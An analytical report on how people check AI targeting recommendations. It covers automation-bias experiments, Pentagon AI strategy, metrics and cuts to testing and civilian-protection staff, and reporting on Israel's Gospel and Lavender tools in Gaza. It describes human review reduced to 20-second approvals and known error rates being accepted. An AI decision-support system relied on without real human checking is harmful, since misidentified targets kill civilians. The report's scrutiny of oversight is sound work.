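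Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that distrust of AI was far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high. The analysis includes 516 cadet rounds, nearly every easier round in which a cadet received AI advice, so it seems to count many where the cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to change. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

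Rejecting good advice can be fatal. The paper gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still going on (8.5 against 4.6 percent). Staff may therefore check more sensibly if they know how well a tool has performed. This is a practical reason to give them error figures, even if the figures are kept secret from everyone else. Good figures also carry a risk of encouraging too much trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people trusted automation too much more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

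*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest experiment with military personnel, found no excessive trust in the targeting system it tested. Shereshevsky and two colleagues tested a replica of a real system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the system, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference.

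A lower approval rate for AI recommendations than for human ones is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer the machine's advice. It is weaker evidence that they catch mistakes, because it doesn't show that the strikes they rejected were the mistaken ones. An officer could approve slightly fewer recommendations from a machine than from a colleague and still check neither set properly.

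The type of advice may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, often doubted that a robot understood morality, and one wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer." People may accept a machine's identification of an object but resist its advice on whether to attack it. If so, a commander could be cautious about approving strikes and still rely on a wrong label that an analyst accepted earlier.

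### Does time pressure make people check less?

The Horowitz and Kahn experiment can't show whether time pressure weakens checks on error. The time limit fell from 10 seconds to 7 in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last. Participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and any of these differences could have been the cause.

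*Split-Second Decisions* tested time pressure directly. Military cadets and officers acted as drone operators and decided whether to bomb a position, with advice from an AI that was sometimes obviously wrong. They were more likely to make a wrong or morally questionable choice when the AI recommended it, but time pressure did not increase this effect. They also felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, especially under high time pressure, though they seemed to feel somewhat more responsible again when its advice was wrong.

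This counts against the simple claim that time pressure makes soldiers obey machines. But people can notice an obvious mistake quickly, and the mistakes that matter most in targeting may be much subtler. The time limits were also very short. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction*, which seems to describe the same task, reports limits of 4 and 15 seconds, well below the 45 seconds an analyst would have at 80 targets an hour.

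Doctors relied more on AI when hurried. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) tested 28 medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which appears to analyse the same experiment, measured how far they moved towards the AI's figure, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. The average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it, but time pressure had no statistically significant effect on the accuracy of their estimates. Greater reliance on AI doesn't necessarily mean more errors, because its effect depends on whether the advice is good.

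More time doesn't guarantee more care either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer more to an AI that was wrong. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people accepted AI recommendations more often when they had longer to decide. An analyst could likewise spend the 105 seconds in the table looking for reasons to agree with the yellow box. Analysts probably need a specific task for the time they save, such as looking at a second source before seeing the software's label.

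### Do volunteers behave like trained staff?

West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of the same age, so experiments on the public may well overestimate how often soldiers would follow it. Training is only one possible reason for the gap. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 percent accuracy in practice rounds compared with 52 percent for the public, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. But cadets are still students. Experienced analysts might do better because they know the work, or worse because they have often seen the tool be right.

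Other differences could make laboratory results too optimistic. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, but a targeting cell may work through the night for weeks. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* tested software that points out possible undersea threats. Tired participants became more confident in their false alarms, but their ability to detect threats did not decline when they used the software. So a tool may keep tired people performing while making it harder for them to notice their own mistakes.

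None of these experiments rewarded people for handling more targets, so none tested the multitask model's main prediction. They show how individuals respond to advice and deadlines when researchers want careful answers. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures could also require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A well-trained analyst who followed those procedures would pass on the algorithm's errors even without a bias towards machines.

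## What do Pentagon rules, budgets and staffing reward?

The Pentagon's leaders shape incentives by deciding which results to measure, which tools to fund and how many people to employ to check them, even though targeting analysts don't earn a bonus for each nomination. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made many of these decisions for AI in a six-page strategy he signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). It applies to the whole Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

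### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth wants seven "pace-setting projects" to lead the shift to an "AI-first" military. Agent Network, the project most relevant to targeting, will develop AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps between finding a target and striking it. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the department, does most of the measuring.

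| What Hegseth ordered | What it measures | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| "Deployment velocity and operational cycle-time metrics" for the seven projects | Speed | Monthly reports to the deputy secretary |
| A ranking of other AI projects | "Speed and impact" | Monthly reports to the deputy secretary |
| "Usage and mission impact metrics" | How much people use a system, and its undefined effect on missions | Most decisions on future funding |
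| The latest models within 30 days of public release | Delay | Which models the department buys |
| Benchmarks for "model objectivity" | Freedom from ideological "tuning" | Which models the department buys |
| A review of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI | Whether an exercise includes AI | The exercise's resources |

None of these orders mentions misidentified targets or civilian casualties. The word "civilian" appears once in the strategy, referring to the department's own staff. The objectivity benchmark comes closest to measuring error, but a model could pass it and still mistake a lorry carrying vegetables for a missile launcher.

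Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He could be right, since falling behind an enemy with better tools might lead to more deaths than software errors would. But that comparison requires an estimate of both risks, and the strategy calls for regular figures on speed without naming any on error.

The passage on testing is ambiguous. Hegseth tells the department to "eliminate blockers" to a list of things that includes data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". Taken literally, this means removing obstacles to testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing policies are themselves obstacles. The second reading seems more likely, because he also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements. However, the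 board can't waive testing required by statute, and speeding up testing doesn't necessarily make it worse.

Hegseth's 30-day deadline for the latest general-purpose models may matter more in practice. An error rate applies to one version of a model, so each new version needs a new test, and a month leaves little time for one. The NGA takes 90 days to validate companies' imagery models. General-purpose models don't make the detections shown as yellow boxes on Maven's map, but language models inside Maven now search those detections for patterns.

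### Could "mission impact" include mistakes?

Hegseth leaves the CDAO to define "mission impact", so it could count wrong identifications against a tool for purely military reasons. The Joint Staff and the regional commands warned the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, that misidentifying targets wastes munitions and takes staff away from their usual duties.

The definition of success could determine which tools the Pentagon keeps. Suppose, with invented figures, that one tool produces 200 target nominations a day, 20 of them wrong, and another produces 120, 2 of them wrong. The first produces more nominations overall and more correct ones, 180 to 118. The second scores higher only if each wrong nomination offsets more than about 3.4 correct ones. Anyone worried about bombing a school would set the penalty much higher, but someone has to choose that penalty, while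 the software produces usage figures automatically.

Usage also depends partly on orders. Under the strategy, exercises that leave AI out risk losing resources, so officers have a reason to switch on a tool whether or not it works well. High usage then helps to justify more funding for the tool.

The preference for such measures predates Hegseth's strategy. Probasco found that General Kurilla held Maven's developers accountable for the efficiency of targeting. Efficiency can include accuracy, since bombing an empty building is wasteful, but it doesn't have to. Hegseth's strategy ties funding across the department to similar measures. According to the multitask model, this is risky if accuracy isn't measured separately.

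Still, a six-page strategy omits many things that other rules require, and its classified annexes may contain error measures. The lack of such measures in the main text is weak evidence of neglect unless the department's other rules and spending also suggest it.

### Maven becomes a permanent programme

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record" by the end of September. This status gives a system its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it "as permanent a position as a program can get" in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

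In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year Maven contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Officials said they expected more demand. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported. The 2.7-fold increase in the contract limit within a year is a strong sign that Maven was a priority for the Pentagon, though it doesn't show how much was spent.

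Fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, is the first full year that the new status could cover. A separate budget line should help Congress see what Maven costs, though it won't necessarily show how much goes to testing.

The new status may improve testing. Feinberg wrote that it would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and create clear accountability for performance. Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven had lacked formal training because it was not a programme of record, and that it had grown so quickly because it had "very little structure". More structure could slow its growth and make it harder to skip tests.

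Feinberg also allowed the under secretary for research and engineering to change the timetable if a step in the transition would "negatively impact delivery" to troops. DefenseScoop describes no similar provision for delaying delivery if the software fails a test.

### What the Pentagon counted as progress

Feinberg called AI-enabled decision-making the "cornerstone" of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a larger plan to connect American sensors, weapons and commanders. The Pentagon requested more than $1.4 billion for the plan in fiscal year 2025. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding these investments or tracking progress towards its goals.

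The successes that officials described to GAO were mostly gains in speed and volume. US Central Command said it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting tools from one series of experiments. The 18th Airborne Corps had processed 55 targets a day in a real operation, and officials thought AI could raise this to 5,000. The corps also reported 62 software updates in ten months and a 600 percent improvement in "software efficiency". GAO, an independent auditor, treated throughput as evidence of success, describing the corps's results as positive and measurable, but gave no error rate alongside these figures.

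GAO's main finding, that the Pentagon couldn't track progress towards its own goals, also complicates the crowding-out argument, because the shortage of error figures may partly reflect poor measurement in general. The department partially accepted GAO's recommendation to build a framework, arguing that an existing management process would provide the information as it matured. GAO lists all three of its recommendations as open.

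### Fewer people to oversee testing

Feinberg's order makes independent testing more valuable because it gives the same officials several jobs. The under secretary for research and engineering takes over authority to approve Maven for use on military networks and must also set up the Barrier Removal Board. The CDAO will manage Maven and write the metrics used to judge which AI projects succeed.

Congress created a separate Pentagon test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to advise the defense secretary on testing in realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, according to Military Times (2025).

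Hegseth's reason was that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. MeriTalk reported that he also expected to save more than $300 million a year. That is about 0.03 percent of the $1.07 trillion budget request in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be the main explanation. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a news report that put the cut to the Pentagon office's budget at 80 percent.

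The armed services still run their own tests. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the staff cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety.

A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Hegseth's staffing figures imply that programmes per employee rose from fewer than two to nearly four. The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know well, or both. They thought this increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

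This is fairly good evidence that a desire for speed weakened oversight, since Hegseth gave rapid deployment as a reason for the cut. But GAO was studying weapon programmes in general, so its findings don't establish that the office had been testing Maven's target recognition, or that anyone tests it less now.

### Cuts to civilian protection

The Pentagon also has procedures for preventing, assessing and responding to civilian harm, set out in Instruction 3000.17 of December 2023. Federal law requires the department to have a civilian harm policy and comply with it, and separately requires it to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. ProPublica reported that about 200 people worked on civilian protection across the department before the cuts.

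The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) draws on an unreleased annual report from the centre. The table combines its figures with those for the test office.

| Office | Staff before | Staff after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test office | 94 | 46 | 51 percent |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 | 78 percent |
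| Central Command's civilian-harm team | 10 | 1 | 90 percent |

The centre's 40 people included contractors, which may explain why other accounts put its staff at about 30.

Two further losses relate more closely to measuring harm and error. From October 2025, the Army stopped funding a data platform that would have standardised the military's records of civilian harm. It also stopped funding instructors for "red teams", which challenge a plan's assumptions, in part to prevent targets from being misidentified.

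The official reasons have varied. Stars and Stripes (2025) linked the cuts to a wider effort to let commanders concentrate on "lethality", and reported that the centre was a target before President Trump took office. In Military.com's *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025), one Army official described the change as part of a streamlining effort and another called it "strategic sidelining".

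The DoD Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own instruction. The under secretary for policy replied that reviews were under way, but rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance with the law. The Joint Staff said the department was still meeting its legal duties.

Some of the problems began before the cuts. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives in its 2022 action plan on civilian harm and partly completed the other four. More than a dozen parts of the department had struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee didn't assign responsibility for each task until December 2024. The Inspector General also found that the regional commands needed common standards for positive identification.

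Civilian-protection staff have begun to produce throughput figures too. The centre developed an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent during an Army exercise. If the labour needed fell by the same proportion, nine people could produce as many assessments as 300 could before, which would more than replace the lost staff on that one task. The Intercept gives no figure for their accuracy.

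The assistant analyses data about the civilian environment, which is different from investigating deaths. Officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff aren't allowed to investigate major incidents such as the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. But a serving defence official said that a tool the centre had helped develop through Maven gave civilians a "better layer of protection".

### Did attention to speed cause the cuts?

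The Pentagon now spends less on measuring harm than it did at the start of 2025, but it seems doubtful that attention to throughput crowded out spending on civilian protection. Those cuts began about a year before Hegseth ordered velocity metrics, and the administration would probably have made them in pursuit of "lethality" even if Maven had never existed.

The case is stronger for the test office, because Hegseth complained about its effect on rapid deployment. The Pentagon raised the limit on Maven's contract the same month he cut the office. The timing suggests consistent priorities, though there is no evidence that money moved from the office to Maven.

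None of this shows that analysts check targets less carefully. Analysts may never have read the strategy, and the Joint Staff updated its targeting doctrine in 2024 to include lessons on civilian harm. A larger civilian-protection centre might not have changed much either. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed one. Evidence of how carefully analysts check targets would have to come from operational records, such as figures on the share of proposed strikes that a red team reviewed before and after the Army stopped funding the instructors.

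### Would Congress require more testing?

The Pentagon issued its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. Because the directive focuses on such weapons, it leaves a gap for software that recommends a target to a person, even though a bad recommendation can lead to the same wrong strike.

The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would close much of the gap. Section 1513 would make the Pentagon update its policies, including the directive, to cover AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force. The policies would have to set requirements for testing, human involvement, auditing and "rapid revalidation", which could help the Pentagon test frequently updated models properly. The committee's summary doesn't specify any measure of misidentification or civilian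 harm, so the effect would depend heavily on how the Pentagon wrote the requirements.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the proposal a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He argued that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise, whereas an AI's reasoning is almost impossible to inspect. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favoured oversight but thought the restrictions would be difficult to loosen quickly enough as the tools improved.

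Section 1512 of the bill would also require a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, while Section 1501 would create a programme to report and analyse AI incidents across the department. That programme could produce a useful record of errors if a wrong target label counts as an incident. The defence act for 2026 already requires the Pentagon to report waivers of Directive 3000.09 to Congress, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, but those reports will reveal little about decision support while the directive doesn't cover it.

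The House committee approved its bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June 2026, MeriTalk reported. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own. The two chambers still had to agree on a single text, so the extension to decision support was not yet law.

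## What does the reporting on Israeli targeting in Gaza show?

The fullest public accounts of how staff check targets suggested by a machine come from Israel. Intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza have told journalists about constant pressure for more targets, checks that lasted seconds, and an error rate that commanders knew about. Nearly all of these officers are anonymous, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of what they say.

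### Gospel and Lavender

The IDF's two best-known tools do different jobs. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures, while Lavender rates people.

A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, describes Gospel as machine-learning software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. Gospel draws on intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks, and produces the coordinates of possible tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite pictures for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Officers told +972 Magazine for its November 2023 investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, that Gospel also recommends the homes of suspected militants as targets.

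Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, according to Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, *‘Lavender’* (2024). The Post's sources said that a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed their phone or address.

Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks Lavender probably uses a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the software a list of known militants and data on a much larger population whose status is unknown. The software finds traits that the known militants share and scores everyone else by resemblance. Because the data include no confirmed civilians, it may not reliably distinguish a militant from a relative or a policeman with similar contacts. The list of militants may also have been wrong. A source who worked with Lavender's developers told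 Abraham that the list included civil defence workers, which would have made the software more likely to flag people like them.

### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

The most quoted figures for how many targets the IDF produces come from a 2023 interview with Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff. He said the IDF had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a new system produced 100 a day during the 11-day war of May 2021.

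Taken literally, that is a 730-fold gain, but Kochavi's baseline of 50 targets a year probably describes quiet years rather than what analysts could do in a war. The IDF struck at least 5,266 targets in Gaza in 2014, seven years before it first used Gospel in an operation. At 50 a year, compiling that list would have taken more than a century. The numbers of targets struck that +972 Magazine collected allow a better comparison.

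| War in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The daily rate in 2023 was roughly two to four times that of the earlier wars, and the IDF could sustain it for longer. Officers said that the air force had run out of militarily valuable targets after 10 days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the IDF created its targeting directorate to prevent such shortages. Two people told the Post that Gospel refilled the target bank when it ran low in 2023.

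Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu pressing for more strikes at a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets.

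Lavender's best-known figure, 37,000 people marked as suspected militants, comes from four of Abraham's anonymous sources. It counts everyone the software flagged, whether or not the IDF attacked them. One of the sources, a senior officer called B., said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number changed all the time because it depended on where officers set the threshold.

### How long did the checks take?

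B. told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked and reviewed dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". After this check, staff considered the expected harm to civilians.

This check can catch a mistake only if the person wrongly marked is female, so it would miss the error B. described as the most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

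The Post's sources said that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender could take anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, they said, analysts needed two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, and the IDF cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any confirmation, and another source said that at times the only check was that the target was male. The 20-second figure may therefore describe the fastest checks, on junior suspects in the first weeks of the war, rather than the usual check.

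The IDF probably had time for longer checks. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If each worked eight hours a day, they could have checked each of the 37,000 people for an hour in about 15 days. It would have taken longer because they also had to vet Gospel's recommendations, but the estimate still suggests that the 20-second checks reflected the IDF's priorities more than a lack of time.

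Several officers said their superiors wanted quantity. A source from the targeting directorate told +972 Magazine, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate." B. said commanders shouted for more targets, and that on days when too few people had high enough ratings, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Another officer added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. If these accounts are accurate, officers met the demand for targets partly by accepting weaker evidence, as the multitask model would predict.

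### What does a 10 percent error rate measure?

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found the system 90 percent accurate in identifying links to Hamas, and the IDF then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

The sample included only people Lavender had marked, so it measured precision, not recall or the false-alarm rate. Ten percent of 37,000 would be 3,700 people, but that is an unreliable estimate even of the errors on the list.

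Sampling error is the smallest problem. If the staff checked 300 people, the true error rate could easily be from 7 to 13 percent, which would mean about 2,600 to 4,800 people were misidentified.

The threshold matters more, because the 90 percent score would no longer apply if officers lowered the threshold after the IDF took its sample. In an example with invented figures, the IDF takes the sample when Lavender has marked 20,000 people, 10 percent of them wrongly. Officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 people with weaker ratings, 30 percent of them wrongly. The list now contains 7,100 errors, or 19 percent. None of the reporting mentions a second sample.

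It is also unclear what counted as correct. Abraham describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere says that the wrong 10 percent were not members of its military wing. A civil defence worker on the Hamas government's payroll might count as affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing, and only membership of the military wing comes close to the legal question of whether the IDF may attack him. The staff presumably also relied on Israeli intelligence files, some of which may have been inputs to Lavender.

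The 3,700 figure is also not a count of wrongful deaths, because the IDF did not attack everyone on the list and some strikes hit homes when the target was out. If it had bombed all 37,000 people at home and killed ten others each time, about 407,000 people would have died, more than five times the total that Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded by February 2026. The figure also leaves out everyone killed beside a correctly identified militant, and that group may be much larger.

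The reports give no comparable error rate for human analysts. B. defended Lavender partly by comparing it with human judgment, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more "than a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". That is a reasonable argument for testing both, but in the only comparison that the Post describes, an internal audit found that one language-processing tool was less accurate than a human officer.

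### The Israeli military's account

The IDF's fullest reply is *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, last updated 19 October 2026). It rejects as "completely false" the claims that these tools select targets autonomously and that the IDF uses them to strike in breach of international law.

The IDF says Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to review. The analyst examines the basis for each suggestion and any other relevant information, then decides whether the object is a military target. The IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says a person's presence in the database can't be the sole basis for identifying them as a target, however accurate the tools are.

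Before a strike, a trained analyst must identify the target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander who was not involved in identifying the target then decides whether to attack, after hearing operational, legal, policy and humanitarian advice. IDF procedures require feasible precautions and a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike. The IDF says the tools make analysts better informed and reduce errors, and it told the Post that, if anything, they had "minimised collateral damage".

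In its April 2024 reply to The Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, and that pilots use onboard systems to drop unguided bombs accurately. It also denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes, and blamed Hamas for placing fighters and weapons among civilians. Abraham's sources partly agreed about Hamas, but said the IDF often chose to bomb suspects in homes where no military activity was taking place.

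The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with what an Israeli officer has said in public. In a February 2023 lecture, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

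The rest of the IDF's account mostly describes rules, and the officers complain that people stopped following them or followed them only in form. An analyst, an approving officer and a commander could all sign off on a name after a 20-second check, without the independent examination that the IDF says it requires. The IDF has not published an error rate. It also has not published how long analysts spent on each target or how many they rejected, which would help to settle the matter.

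### How reliable is the testimony?

Abraham interviewed six officers for the Lavender investigation. They had first-hand experience, and some admitted to conduct that reflects badly on them, which makes it less likely that they invented their accounts. The Post notes that describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel, so they have good reason to stay anonymous. But outsiders can't check their roles or how much of the system each of them saw.

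The sources also contradict one another about when the mass bombing of junior militants happened. Some said that the IDF approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one said that a few weeks later it extended the attacks to everyone Lavender had marked. But another, E., said that the mass bombing took place only in the first week or two. If E. is right, the attacks were ending just as the IDF gave its approval, and Lavender may have contributed to far fewer deaths than the 37,000 figure suggests.

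The Post separately interviewed more than a dozen people, who supported the account of Lavender's scores, the reduced checks and the male-only test. The New York Times' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) found that Israel had severely weakened its safeguards for civilians and used flawed methods to find targets. It drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped select or vet targets, according to Country News. Some people may have spoken to more than one outlet, but the three investigations are unlikely to all rest on the same few witnesses.

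The main addition since then is the documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that it draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel. Abraham directed it with Rachel Szor, so it adds witnesses but does not independently check his earlier work. According to Ben Kimon (2026), writing for the Israeli news site ynet, the IDF rejected the film's claim that officers had approved strikes expected to kill hundreds of civilians.

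The claim that checks were reduced therefore seems well supported, at least for some units early in the war. The 10 percent error rate and the peak of 37,000 are less well supported, because both figures still depend on Abraham's sources.

### What caused the civilian deaths?

Gaza's Health Ministry, which is part of the Hamas government, had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. It doesn't separate civilians from fighters. Ben Daniel notes that Israeli military officials, who had long disputed the ministry's figures, in January reportedly accepted a toll of around 70,000. No one has published a breakdown of these deaths by which tool helped choose the target, and Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where the IDF used each tool.

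To see how much the possible causes might matter, suppose the IDF bombs 1,000 homes, killing the marked man and ten civilians each time, and 10 percent of the marked men are also civilians. One source used the same ratio of one militant to ten civilians as an illustration.

| Change | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 10,100 |
| No wrongly marked men, so 100 fewer strikes | 9,000 |
| Five civilians killed in each home instead of ten | 5,100 |
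| Half as many strikes | 5,050 |

Perfect identification would save 1,100 civilians, while halving the number killed in each home would save 5,000.

The military changed how many casualties it permitted. The New York Times reported that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told the Post that the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. The military acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed, but said its methods were lawful. B. said that the limit for junior suspects at one point fell from 15 to five, which made attacks "really difficult" when whole families were at home, and that commanders later raised it again. If this account is correct, whether many families survived depended on the limit commanders set, even with the same software.

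Casualty records also suggest that individual strikes became deadlier. According to UN figures cited by +972 Magazine, 20 families lost ten or more members in the 2014 war, compared with at least 312 by 11 November 2023. The number of families was nearly 16 times as high, while the number of targets was less than three times as high. Either strikes on crowded homes or fewer warnings would explain the difference. The air force's chief of staff said it no longer fired a small warning shot at the roof "where there is an enemy". Airwars separately documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

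The choice of weapon probably added to the toll. Three of Abraham's sources said that the IDF used only unguided bombs on junior suspects, to save expensive ones, and that these usually destroyed the whole house. US intelligence estimated in late 2023 that about 45 percent of the air force's munitions in Gaza were unguided. The sources' account is compatible with the IDF's statement that most were guided, because the unguided ones could still have fallen mainly on junior suspects' homes.

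Software errors may have mattered more in counting civilians than in identifying militants. One soldier told the Post about a program that estimated how full a building was by comparing the number of phones connected to a nearby tower with the number of residents. If the estimate was 25 percent or less, the system showed green and the case could go to a commander. The soldier said the program missed children without phones and people whose phones were off. If half the residents were children without phones and half the adults' phones had dead batteries, a full building would show green.

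Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders already intended mass killing and that AI made it possible on this scale. The tools probably were necessary for marking tens of thousands of junior suspects in weeks, but they were less necessary for destruction in general. Half of the 2,687 targets that the IDF struck in the first five days were "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, and the IDF had bombed such targets since 2014. Two days after the Hamas attack, the IDF's spokesman said the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy".

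### Did the IDF stop measuring error, or decide to accept it?

If Abraham's sources are right, the IDF measured Lavender's errors before relying on it and decided that 10 percent was acceptable. One officer who defended the decision said that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target", where "incriminate" means to establish that a person is a militant. He thought only senior commanders deserved an analyst's time. This account doesn't fit the simplest version of crowding out, in which nobody looks at error because the focus is on speed figures.

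But crowding out also includes acting less on known errors, and some of the officers said they did this for speed. B. said that skipping the review of Lavender's assessments saved time and allowed the mass production of targets. Commanders may still have valued the lives of the people wrongly marked so little that they would have accepted the same errors without any pressure for volume. Several sources described a desire for revenge after 7 October. Separating these explanations would require knowing whether the checks returned once the demand for targets fell. Abraham's sources said that the IDF had stopped mass-producing junior targets by April 2024, partly because of American pressure, but they did not say whether analysts then checked the remaining targets more carefully.

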